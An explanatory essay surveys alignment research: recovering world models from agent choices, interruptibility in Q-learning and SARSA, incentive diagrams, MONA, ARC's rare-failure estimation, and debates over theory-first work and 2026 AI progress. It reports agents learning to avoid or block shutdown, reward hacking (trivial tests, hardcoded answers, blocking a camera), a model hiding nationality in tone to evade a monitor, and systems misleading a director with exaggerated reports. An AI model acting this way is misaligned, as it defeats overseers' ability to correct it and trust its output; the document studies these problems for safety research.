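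It also requires labels, because the reward function has to respond when the AI thinks about how a person feels. Developers therefore need to know which of the AI's concepts stand for human emotions, even if the rest of the world model stays unreadable. Byrnes considers giving the AI emotions of its own, from which it could learn to recognise other people's, or building the concepts in by hand. He leans towards letting the AI learn the concepts by watching people, after which developers would look for them inside the model.

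They would also have to decide how long to keep teaching. If a lie detector keeps correcting the AI's reactions, the AI will eventually invent reports that mislead the director and still pass. If the corrections stop, the AI's understanding will keep changing while its reactions stay fixed, until they no longer apply to what they were meant for. Byrnes finds both outcomes unacceptable.

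## What can be proved about an agent whose internals no person can read?

People have to find a learned concept before they can attach a goal to it. Some researchers try to avoid this step by proving things about an agent from what it does or from the rule that trained it, or by having a computer calculate its behaviour from weights that no person has interpreted.

### Asking an agent to choose between goals

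Suppose the solar-cell laboratory buys an agent from another company and can see only its actions. A technician wants to know whether the agent has learned how often heating a coated cell produces a smooth film. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that the technician can find out from the agent's choices if the agent is good at a wide enough range of goals.

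The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states and actions. The probability P that a given action in state s leads to state s′ never changes. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. It has a *failure rate* of δ if, for every goal in the range, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. A goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals the agent must meet in sequence.

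Suppose heating produces a smooth film 30% of the time. The technician asks the agent to heat a coated cell ten times and gives it a choice of two buttons. If it presses A first, it wins with at most k smooth films. If it presses B first, it wins with more than k. For k = 2, the chance of winning is 38% with A and 62% with B, so a perfect agent presses B. For k = 3, the chances are 65% and 35%, so it presses A. The agent switches at 3 out of 10, which gives an estimate of 0.3 for the probability of a smooth film. The technician only needs to see which button the agent presses, so nobody has to heat anything.

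A less capable agent gives a less precise answer. With a failure rate of 0.5, it could switch anywhere from k = 2 to k = 4, which puts the estimate between 0.2 and 0.4. More attempts at heating narrow the range. Each attempt adds two subgoals and the button adds one, so N attempts make a goal of depth n = 2N + 1. The error of the estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

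For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101 (50 attempts), this is √(0.5/90) ≈ 0.075. Halving the error takes four times as many attempts.

Richens and colleagues conclude that any agent this capable must have learned a predictive model of its world, even if nobody built one into it. The proof shows that the agent's choices contain this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

The bound is least helpful for rare events. If heating makes a cell explode one time in a thousand, the bound for the same agent and 50 attempts allows an error of 0.0047, nearly five times the true probability. An agent can therefore meet the condition even if its world model leaves out the explosions.

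The result also fails completely for agents that pursue only immediate goals. These agents need to know only which next action is best. If heating and cooling are equally likely to produce a smooth film, either choice is optimal, whether that probability is 1% or 99%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can recover the probability from such an agent's choices.

They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a randomly generated world with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents that had learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for agents with 500 steps to 0.034 for those with 10,000. Raising the depth to 600 reduced the error for the 10,000-step agents only to 0.031, probably because most of the remaining error came from the agents themselves. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no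 guarantee about these agents, but the procedure still worked.

These agents planned with an explicit world model, which the procedure could not access. The experiment therefore shows that people can recover a model they know is there. It is weaker evidence about a network built without an explicit one.

In Mayer's design, the world model is a separate part, so people could skip the procedure, give the model a situation and an action, and look at its prediction. Extraction matters more for an agent such as a language model, which has no separate world model to query. In both cases, people need names for the situations they ask about. The technician can find out whether the agent expects the director to release money after an exaggerated report only if "the report is exaggerated" is already on the list of states. If the agent has discovered a trick that involves something nobody thought to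 list, these questions won't reveal it.

The number of questions also grows quickly with the size of the world. The test world has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities, while a world with a million states and 100 actions has 10¹⁴. The technician also has to assume that the agent is trying to win, because an agent that recognised the questions as a test and had a goal of its own could press whichever button served that goal.

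*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original restrictions, so the agent may choose at random and may be unable to see which state it is in. The failure rate has to be below 0.5, because an agent that chooses between the two buttons by coin toss wins half the time without knowing anything about P.

Even an agent that can't see the world must know the world's probabilities, because the goals have no time limit. After pressing a button, the agent can wander at random until it happens to be in the right state and take the right action, so only the choice of button requires knowledge. The agent may even reach the goal without noticing. But the goals refer to the true states, so somebody has to be able to name those states. Cifuentes notes that if the goals mention only what the agent can observe, the agent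 can be perfect without knowing the hidden world at all.

### Certifying one piece of knowledge at a time

The theorem about general agents requires the same failure rate on every goal up to a given depth. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is unrealistic. An agent that is 95% as likely as the best possible agent to get through one locked door is only 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 49% as likely to get through 14 in a row. An imperfect agent can't keep its failure rate fixed as goals get deeper, so people can't get a more accurate world model simply by setting deeper goals.

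Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time, such as the step from a coated cell to a smooth film, and they ask narrower questions. The agent chooses between aiming for exactly r smooth films in N attempts and aiming for exactly r + 1. A perfect agent prefers r when the transition's probability, P, is below (r + 1)/(N + 1). If P is 0.3 and there are ten attempts, the agent prefers 3 films to 2, which shows that P is at least 3/11, and 3 to 4, which shows that P is at most 4/11. The estimate is the midpoint, 0.318.

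If the agent's failure rate on these questions is at most δ, and δ is below 0.5, the error is at most

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For 50 attempts, P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the new bound is 0.012 + 0.031, or about 0.044, compared with 0.075 from the earlier bound. But the second term does not shrink as N grows, so with these values of P and δ the earlier bound becomes tighter after about 240 attempts. The new bound is better when the agent is very reliable or the goals are fairly short.

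Few transitions pass a strict test. In a world with 20 states, 26% of the sampled transitions passed with 25 attempts and a failure rate of 1%, and 7% passed with 100 attempts. Lu and colleagues also tried the method in a maze with 625 positions. The agent consistently fetched a key and opened a door when they were placed on certified transitions, but it often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were placed on transitions that had failed the test.

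To issue a certificate, people need the true probability or a good estimate of it, perhaps from a simulator or past records. The method therefore checks an agent against facts people already know. This could be useful before trusting the agent with a long task, since it shows which steps the agent understands. It is less useful for finding out what the agent knows that people don't. The laboratory has no record of how often its director believes exaggerated reports, so it could not certify that the agent knows this. Even with such a record, the laboratory would learn that the agent knows lying works, but not whether the agent will lie.

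### Learning rules and the off switch

People can also prove things about the rule that trains an agent. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong did this in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), which examines whether an agent will learn to avoid being switched off. They compared two standard reinforcement learning rules, Q-learning and SARSA.

Both rules keep a number Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, which estimates how much reward will follow. After the agent acts, receives a reward r and arrives in a new state s′, the rule moves Q(s, a) towards a target. Without the usual discount on later rewards, the targets are

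Q-learning: r + the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′,

SARSA: r + Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the action that the agent takes next.

A hypothetical laboratory robot can test cells in either of two rooms. A test in the first room is worth 10 points, but half the time an operator overrides the robot there and makes it leave, and it gets no points. A test in the second room is worth 6 points, and nobody interferes.

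SARSA learns from what happens next, including the forced exits. It values going to the first room at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, so the robot learns to work in the second room, where nobody can stop it. A robot with more options might learn to block the operator's switch. Q-learning uses the best action available in the first room, which is to run the test, however often the operator prevents it. It values that room at 10, so the robot keeps going there. The robot has no reason to resist the operator, because being stopped doesn't lower Q-learning's estimate.

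Setting a′ to the action the robot would have chosen without the operator is a small change that makes SARSA behave the same way. Under either rule, the operator must interrupt rarely enough, at least early on, for the robot to try every action many times.

This is close to what Mayer is looking for. Anyone can see from a line of code that forced exits don't enter the target, whatever numbers the agent has learned. But the result depends on how the interruption works. If the operator cuts the power in the middle of a test, the robot has chosen to run the test and received nothing. The value of running a test then falls to 5 because Q-learning averages in the failures, and the robot moves to the second room.

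A planner with a world model would lose this indifference too. It would predict that the operator's arrival would often make plans involving the first room fail, so it would choose the second room. To prevent this, its designers would have to make it score each plan as if nobody would interrupt.

### Drawing an agent's incentives

Interruption is one example of something an agent might gain by controlling. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general test that uses a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram has a node for the agent's decision, a node for what the agent maximises, and nodes for other relevant things in the world. An arrow means that one thing directly affects another. Their example is a system that chooses posts to show someone and maximises clicks:

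```
posts shown ──→ user's opinions ──→ clicks
     │                                ↑
     └────────────────────────────────┘
```

The posts the system chooses affect the number of clicks directly, because some are more interesting. They also change the user's opinions, and a user with more extreme opinions may click more predictably. Arrows run from the decision through the opinions to the clicks, so the system may have an *instrumental control incentive* to change the opinions, meaning it could get more clicks by influencing them.

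If no chain of arrows in the diagram runs from the decision through a variable to what the agent maximises, the agent cannot have an incentive to control that variable, whatever the numbers behind the arrows are. If there is a chain, some choice of numbers would create the incentive, though the actual numbers might not. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) separates incentives from mere wishes by requiring that the agent be able to affect the variable. A solar-cell system might do better in sunnier weather, but if it can't affect the weather, it has no incentive to control it.

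The designers of the recommendation system could remove the incentive by rewarding the clicks predicted from the opinions the user had before seeing any posts. The posts would still change the user's opinions, and might make them more extreme by accident, but the system would gain nothing from this. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) finds that the same test applies to intention. An agent can intentionally bring about an outcome only if the outcome helps it get what it maximises.

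People can use the test without reading the agent's internals, but they have to draw the diagram correctly. In the solar-cell case, a chain runs from the report through the director's beliefs and the budget to the finished cell, so the system has a possible incentive to influence what the director believes. Someone who forgot that the director reads the reports would leave out an arrow and wrongly conclude that the system has no such incentive. People therefore need to understand the agent's surroundings instead of its internals, and they usually know more about the surroundings.

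### Rewarding foresight without rewarding results

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this kind of analysis to design a way of training. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want to stop agents from learning plans that earn a high reward over several steps in ways their designers would reject. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent chooses each action to maximise the reward for that step plus all the rewards to come:

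r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + ….

Under MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", it maximises only

r₁ + (an overseer's approval of the action).

The overseer approves an action if it looks useful for what comes later, without seeing how things turn out. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

Suppose a solar-cell system writes a summary that another program uses to divide up the laboratory's money. The system finds an odd wording that makes the program release 10 units instead of 5. The overseer doesn't notice the trick and gives both versions an approval of 4. Ordinary training adds the later money to the score, so it teaches the odd wording. Under MONA, both versions score 4, so the system has no reason to prefer the odd one.

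In the language of the diagrams, a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present state, reward and approval, but not later ones. Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests. Its code looked good on these but did badly on better tests that the model had not seen. The model trained with MONA received less of the measured reward but wrote better code.

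In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then used only the rewritten version to decide. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to encode nationality in the tone of its rewrites. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

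The monitor had less to do with this than it might seem. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its effect and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid nationality, probably because it was already reluctant to mention it before training.

The third setting was a small grid where an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game as soon as it detected a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole. The MONA agent pushed in one box, as its designers intended.

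The protection disappears if approval depends on results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish each case and used the outcome as the approval. The model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the copy responded to that signal.

MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that recognises the test questions and prints stored answers. If the laboratory's director is the overseer, an exaggerated report can win approval as soon as the director reads it. Designers therefore need steps small enough for an overseer to judge and an overseer who is hard to fool.

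MONA also makes an agent less capable. AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts, so an overseer would probably have discouraged it. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, which they considered weak enough to monitor in other ways, but they expect a method like it to be necessary once agents find plans that nobody can evaluate.

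### Is a trained network the agent in the proof?

The results about interruption, incentives and MONA all describe what a training rule favours or what an ideal agent would do. A trained network may do something else. The proof for Q-learning assumes a table with a separate entry for every state and action. In a neural network all the estimates share the same weights, so training on one situation can change the estimates for others.

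Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning gives a model to pursue such tricks, but does not guarantee that the model won't pursue them. Language models already produce coherent paragraphs after training to predict one token at a time, so short-sighted training doesn't necessarily produce short-sighted behaviour. A model may also bring tendencies from earlier training, as the loan experiment suggests. A model that arrived with a goal of its own might plan several steps ahead even though MONA would not reward it for doing so.

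The addition network had the same gap between its training rule and what it learned, and that gap also limits the proofs about quantilizers and the imitator that asks for help. An incentive analysis still gives a reason to prefer one kind of training to another, because an agent under strong pressure to deceive is more likely to learn to deceive, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the trained system.

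Richens and colleagues' theorem avoids this difficulty. It requires the agent to succeed at certain goals, which people can at least partly test, and assumes nothing about the agent's training or what it is trying to maximise. But the theorem doesn't help with an agent known only to do well on immediate rewards. That may be all people know about a MONA agent, because the short-sightedness that makes its training safer also makes its choices less informative.

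### Calculating rare failures from the weights

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) takes a trained network as it is and tries to calculate how often it will fail. The usual alternative is to run the network many times and count the failures, but this can miss rare failures. If a system causes a disaster once in a million reports, a test of 10,000 reports has a 99% chance of finding none. If the system then writes 100 million reports, it will cause about 100 disasters.

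A calculation can find a failure that no test has shown. Suppose an artificial neuron adds two readings and triggers something harmful if the total is above 7. The readings are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their total then follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of √2, so the chance that it is above 7 is about 4 in 10 million. Someone who knows the weights can work this out without running the neuron.

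ARC has extended this idea to random multilayer perceptrons, which are networks with several layers of such neurons. Winer describes an algorithm that starts from a bell-shaped distribution of inputs and calculates summary statistics for each layer from those of the layer before. The first statistics are the average and the spread, and adding more makes the estimate more accurate. To reach a given accuracy, averaged over networks with random weights, the algorithm needs less computation than sampling, which means running the network on random inputs. ARC's *matching sampling principle* is the conjecture that every kind of network has an estimator that is at least as good as sampling in this average sense.

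Such estimators are unusual in that they never extrapolate from examined behaviour to unexamined behaviour. Winer illustrates this with the share of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If 60 of the first 100 numbers checked do, sampling suggests 60% for the whole range. An estimator of ARC's kind starts from a presumed share of half, corrects for the 100 numbers checked, and ends up barely above 50%. The rule matters for safety because a deceptive system might behave well in every case that people examine.

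### What training puts into the weights

Trained networks are much harder to analyse than random ones, because training creates connections that a simple calculation leaves out. If the two readings in the example always have the same value, their total has a standard deviation of 2. The chance of harm is then about 2.3 in 10,000, over 600 times the estimate obtained by treating them as independent. ARC hopes to detect structure like this as training adds it, and to give it to the estimator as advice. People would not have to understand the advice, because the estimator would use it directly.

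Winer thinks that watching training is necessary. Cryptographers believe someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs for each input. If a network's weights were scrambled like that, analysing them after training would be hopeless.

The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce AlphaZero's vast list of weights. That description is short, but turning it into weights means repeating the training. Winer suggests that useful advice might consist of a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run. In this way, a theory of how a system learns could help a computer predict what the system will do, even if no person could read what it had learned.

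So far this is mostly a hope. In 2026, Winer wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be a huge red flag. ARC had also spent very little time on realistic inputs. It plans to learn from samples how often people ask for different kinds of help, and to calculate how the network responds. It relies on samples for the first part because ordinary questions aren't designed to fool anyone. Keeping the two parts separate would be harder if attackers or other AI systems chose the questions.

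Another idea is to detect when a network gives a good answer for the wrong reasons. Winer could not say how this would work and did not think anyone else at ARC could either.

The full plan is to train the network until its estimated risk of catastrophe is acceptably low. This demands a lot of the estimator, because training may find weights that lower the estimate without lowering the risk. The estimator also needs catastrophe defined precisely as a mathematical function that scores the network's outputs or the resulting states of the world. For the solar-cell system, someone would have to write a function that distinguishes a director with good reason to be satisfied from one the system has misled. Winer considers this distinction a real technical problem, and thinks the most neglected part of ARC's work is choosing what to align a system to.

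## Should a theory of intelligence come before alignment work?

People could try to decide what an AI should pursue, and how to make it do so, before anyone knows how it will think. In the comments under *Goal*, Byrnes suggests that researchers assume the world model is a Bayes net, which would also test how far this approach can get. He expects Mayer to find very little connection between that format and alignment, however long he thinks about it. If Mayer does find something, he can publish it without making AI more capable, because Bayes nets are already well known.

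Several results support Byrnes because none of them required first explaining how a mind builds a model of the world. The bound on quantilizers requires only a trusted distribution of actions, and incentive diagrams require only a map of what affects what. Wentworth described the pointers problem using ordinary latent variables.

Other results depend on how a particular kind of system learns. In gradient routing, the reserved part of the network also came to represent related words that nobody had labelled. Researchers could hardly have discovered this by thinking about Bayes nets. Byrnes's work on reward functions also relies on a theory of how the brain learns, though he thinks researchers already know enough about the brain to start without new capabilities research.

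### Logic gates and tetrahedra

Mayer thinks it is backward to start from an alignment problem. He compares it to learning how a computer works by first studying DRAM, the memory chips in most modern computers. Someone who does this may not see why storing a bit is important, while someone who starts with logic gates and arithmetic circuits will soon see what a memory chip has to do. Mayer sees *embedded agency*, the problem of how an agent can reason about a world that contains it, as similar to DRAM. Researchers will have to solve it at some point, but he doubts that they will learn the most about intelligence by studying it.

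This is a good argument for learning the basics first, but it leaves out what the computer is for. Understanding logic gates lets us explain how a machine adds two numbers, but it doesn't help us decide which numbers are worth adding.

Another commenter makes a stronger case for theory. They doubt that anyone could keep a system on target as it learns without a model of how it will change. That model, they argue, requires a model of what the system is. They expect a formal definition of alignment to depend on a formal theory of agents, as the definition of a tetrahedron depends on a geometry. Mayer answers that people can define tetrahedra in other geometries, and can reason about all solids with ten corners without picking a specific one. The commenter replies that a tetrahedron in another geometry would not be quite the same concept.

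The angles of a triangle on a flat sheet add up to 180 degrees, but this rule fails on a globe. A triangle that runs from the North Pole to the equator, a quarter of the way around it, and back to the pole has three 90-degree angles. Something similar may happen to "manipulation" if, as Byrnes suspects, people understand it through a mistaken picture of free will. His own work is thus some evidence that alignment concepts depend on a theory of agents, although the theory he needs is about wants and decisions and has little to do with the format of the world model.

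Researchers who start with a theory of intelligence may also concentrate on the wrong questions. The commenter who described moving a sofa through a doorway called this *streetlighting*, after the person who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Researchers can test an explanation of how a system recognises sofas by building the system, but they have no comparable test for an explanation of what goals the system will have after it has learned much more. Mayer thought most early AI researchers had made this mistake.

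### Is intelligence more like momentum or fitness?

The disagreement about which should come first is partly about whether there is a simple theory of intelligence to find. *Something like realism about rationality* traces the name of this debate to September 2018, when the AI researcher Richard Ngo described a mindset in which intelligence is "more like momentum than like fitness". Momentum is mass times velocity, which can be calculated for any object. Evolutionary fitness is also a useful idea, but no simple equation gives the fitness of a particular beetle, because it depends on the beetle's body, genes and surroundings. Ngo doubted that intelligence was like momentum, since human brains and neural networks are both messy.

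Demski replied that a theory would be worth having even if intelligence was like fitness. Nobody can write down an organism's fitness function, but biologists still gained a great deal from the theory of evolution. A more sceptical commenter asked what people had built with the theory of evolution. Engineers can build a search engine on top of logic gates because each layer is predictable enough that people working on the next can ignore its details. A vaguer theory supports conclusions only about things close to it, as when evolution explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. The commenter thought that MIRI's theories would be similarly vague and that real AI systems were at least two layers away from them.

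The number of layers matters because errors accumulate. If each layer's predictions hold 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on five layers holds only 59% of the time. Another commenter pointed out that designers can allow for errors. A computer can keep working when some of its transistors fail, because the layers above tolerate some failures. But designers need to know roughly how often a part fails, and nobody has such figures for a theory of intelligence.

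One defender of theory argued that intelligence looks messy because people examine particular cases in detail. A theory of planets in general should be simpler than a description of the Earth, and a theory of all possible minds should be simpler than a description of one brain. A critic replied that algorithms don't get simpler as they get better. The ordinary way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about n³ steps, while more complicated methods take about n^2.8, and still more complicated ones about n^2.4. The defender answered that people could still understand the limits, either by finding the best method or by proving that better methods keep getting more complicated.

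This answer helps a theorist who wants to know the limits of what any learner can achieve. It helps Mayer less because he wants to write the algorithms by hand, and long before they reach those limits, they may become too complicated to write.

Ngo later said he had come to believe something very close to the view he had criticised. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he describes the principles of agency as "scale-free", so that evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment. If he is right, alignment researchers would have a reason to study how departments exaggerate their results to get bigger budgets, as well as how neural networks learn.

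### Kosoy's theory of learning agents

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has one of the most developed plans for a theory of intelligence. In Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, she defines an agent as a system that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world it is part of, and uses them to make long-term plans. She wants to make this definition exact and work out what follows from it. Her *learning-theoretic agenda* starts from AIXI and standard reinforcement learning theory, and adds what they lack.

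Kosoy argues that trial and error can produce capable agents without anyone understanding them, as evolution did, but that no similar process leads agents towards human values. She also thinks that laws to slow AI down only gain time, and that developing theory is the most important use of that time. Her theory has to cover people as well as machines, because an AI that learns human values needs some account of what it means for a person to have them. She doesn't start from deep learning because nobody has a good mathematical explanation of why it works.

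A major part of the agenda is *infra-Bayesianism*, which addresses a weakness in AIXI and other Bayesian agents. Their guarantees usually require one of their hypotheses to be the true description of the world. The real world contains the agent itself and other systems at least as complicated, so no practical list of hypotheses will include a complete description. An agent may then become very confident in a false hypothesis.

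An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some probabilities unspecified. Suppose one coating gives a smooth film between 20% and 90% of the time, another does so between 40% and 50% of the time, and the agent has no basis for judging which values in these ranges are more likely. A Bayesian who treats all values in each range as equally likely picks the first coating, because it averages 55% and the second averages 45%. An infra-Bayesian agent picks the second, because it guarantees at least 40% and the first guarantees only 20%.

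This cautious rule can make an agent abandon its own plans. Suppose a coin pays 10 points if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the agent chooses between a bold action and a safe one. One hypothesis gives heads a probability of 0.2, and the other gives it 0.8. The bold action pays nothing under the first hypothesis and 6 points under the second, while the safe action pays 4 under both. Before the flip, the values are:

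| Plan after heads | First hypothesis | Second hypothesis | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Safe | 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.8 | 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2 | 5.2 |

The agent plans to take the bold action. But if the coin lands heads and the agent stops considering tails, the worst case is 0 for the bold action and 4 for the safe one, so it switches to the safe action.

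Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by keeping the value of the outcomes that did not happen. It evaluates an action by

the lowest value of λE_μ[f] + b over all the hypotheses,

where E_μ[f] is the expected score under the probabilities μ, λ is the weight the hypothesis has left, and b is the value it has carried forward. After heads, the two hypotheses keep offsets of 8 and 2 from the tails branch. The agent therefore compares the same numbers as before and sticks to its plan.

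In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working agent of this kind. It handles only small problems with a finite number of outcomes and no changing state. When the agent had no basis for assigning some of the probabilities, its worst-case regret (how far it fell short of the best policy) was lower than that of standard agents.

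They also tested it on *Newcomb's problem*, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or also take a second box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expects the agent to leave the second box. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents that take only the closed box average $990,000, and agents that take both average $11,000. The infra-Bayesian agent found the best strategy, while agents based on classical decision theories did worse. The laboratory's director could be a predictor of this sort, since a director who expects exaggeration will discount every report, including the true ones.

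There is more theory than software. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) proves limits on regret for learners whose hypotheses leave some probabilities unspecified. Its algorithm treats each hypothesis as a gambler betting on the next observation and gives more weight to those that win. In June 2025, Kosoy followed it with another paper on learning.

These results are progress on how an agent can act well in a world it can't fully describe, but so far they mostly make an agent better at getting reward. If the reward counts only electricity, a more robust agent will pursue electricity more reliably. Kosoy can reply that this is a foundation and that the theory of human values comes later. That is a reasonable order for a science, but it means the theory could help people build AI before it could help them align it.

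### How a theory could do harm

Byrnes objects to Mayer's project for this reason. He considers any gain in readability over language models a very minor benefit. He also thinks language models may stop improving before they become AGI. In that case, Mayer's system would be the one that made AGI possible, and its readability advantage would matter little.

His main practical worry is that an AGI built to Mayer's plan would need far less computing power than a language model, probably by orders of magnitude. He thinks a single consumer graphics card could run one, so a great many people could do so once the algorithm was known. Governments can keep track of large data centres, but not of every gaming computer.

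Progress might also become more abrupt. A well-designed learner would need fewer examples because its designers had already ruled out many wrong answers. Byrnes thinks this would shorten or eliminate the period when AIs are clumsy and about as able as a mediocre person. People could use such a period to find problems while the systems were still weak enough to correct.

Byrnes adds that language models have some safety advantages that Mayer's system might lack. They learn from human writing, use many human concepts and often reason in words. Lindsey's account of newer Claude models suggests that the advantage of reasoning in words is already getting weaker. The models still use human concepts, which matters a great deal if developers need to find "honesty" inside them.

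Byrnes also argues that faster progress leaves less time for safety research. He uses *endgame safety* for the work that is possible only when powerful AI is nearly or already here, such as checking each line of its code for bugs. Everyone agrees that this work is necessary, but he thinks it is a mistake to hurry towards the endgame. If powerful AI is ten years away and the endgame lasts two, researchers have twelve years. Bringing the endgame forward by ten years leaves them with two.

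A commenter on this argument doubted that anyone really wanted to throw those years away. A more serious case for hurrying is that if AGI arrives before people have built up a lot of spare computing power, it may improve more slowly, giving researchers more time when it matters most. Byrnes replied that this depends on guessing what will hold progress back. He believes there is already enough computing power for a rapid takeoff, so waiting would add little danger. He suggests that researchers who say they need to know how AGI works before they can start should prepare for each possible answer, or work on something else until somebody publishes the right one.

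### Secrecy, time and partial results

Mayer first proposes keeping the algorithm secret, because it would be dangerous if it spread. But secrecy also makes research harder to check. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani) describes how Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, study its internal data in 2026, then removed parts of METR's report. In a statement printed by ETV Bharat (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that details of what was speeding up the company's research could give others "a roadmap". He accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to verify. Mayer's team would face the same trade-off, with fewer resources to protect its secrets and no product to show that its ideas work.

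Mayer's second answer is that there isn't enough time to work out alignment first. He says doing so might be safer if people could coordinate, but it seems slower. Yet a theory of intelligence could take just as long. MIRI spent years on foundational mathematics, then turned mainly to public outreach and policy because it thought too little time was left. At the time of her interview, Kosoy, by contrast, expected dangerous AI to be several decades away.

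His third answer was to the commenter with the tetrahedron, who argued that a full theory of alignment would also explain how to build AI. If researchers prove that a system stays on target as long as it changes only in certain ways, and that efficient intelligent systems change only in those ways, they have also learned something about how to design an efficient intelligent system. The commenter called a theory of intelligence the "negative image" of a theory of alignment, and expected it to be trivial to turn a robust alignment scheme into a recipe for AGI.

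Mayer replied that parts of the solution might reveal much less. For example, a way to keep an AI from resisting being switched off would help little in building an AI, while a method for learning a model of the game Minecraft would help a lot. The commenter agreed. Orseau and Armstrong's small change to SARSA is a real example of a solution that reveals little, since it doesn't make a robot any smarter. Quantilizers and MONA make systems less capable. But Mayer's own example counts against his project, because a program that learns to model a world is much closer to the Minecraft method than to the shutdown solution.

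Nate Soares of MIRI makes a similar argument about understanding existing AI systems. He expects researchers who look inside a network to find a tangle of inefficient tricks. Untangling it would make the system easier to aim, but also faster and more accurate, and he thinks the first big capability gains would come before the first big alignment gains. Somebody could then use the improvements without finishing the safety work.

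Soares nevertheless thinks that alignment needs a science of minds, and he worries about the first time anyone has to rely on it. Newton's mechanics passed a huge number of tests but would still fail for a probe travelling at half the speed of light, whose clock would fall more than three hours behind each day. A theory of AI might likewise work in every laboratory test and fail once the system had a real chance to take power. Soares would therefore rather people stopped building smarter AIs and looked for other routes to a good future, such as uploading human minds. Mayer has the same goal but wants to build an AI to achieve it.

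### What 2026 changes

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes only a minority of progress to more training compute and spending on data. If so, spreading knowledge of algorithms is especially dangerous, because copying an idea is much easier than building a data centre.

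In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), published that February, Byrnes had given a much lower estimate for one part of this progress. Apart from the transformer itself and well-chosen settings for it, he thinks changes to the core learning algorithm have made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018. He checks this against nanochat, a small language model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 on one set of tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat costs $73, which is roughly 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that the saving might break down as

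6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600.

Estimates of algorithmic progress depend on what people count. Everything except cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 100, but the learning algorithm in Byrnes's sense accounts for only a factor of 5. So Kaplan and Byrnes may disagree less than it seems.

Byrnes cares about this because it affects how quickly a new kind of AI could become superintelligent. If researchers usually get a method close to its best possible efficiency soon after they start using it, a new approach could go from first working to superintelligence very quickly. If they need thousands of person-years of small improvements, the rise should be slower. He thinks the history of language models favours the first view, though not strongly. He also expects the next approach to need little computing power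 and no large training dataset, so researchers could test ideas much faster. Even if thousands of person-years of work are needed, AIs could do that research in a short time.

AI systems are already speeding up AI development. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the estimate is uncertain and ranges from about 1.3 to 3 times. Chan and Huamani report that METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the reason and thought much of the increase came from AI itself. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi says that a simple extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

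This makes the endgame argument less persuasive when applied to work on language models, because a small group of theorists can hardly bring the endgame forward by ten years if it has already begun. The argument is still strong for Mayer's project, because an efficient new kind of learner could give many more people access to a technology that today requires large companies, and AI systems could help them improve it.

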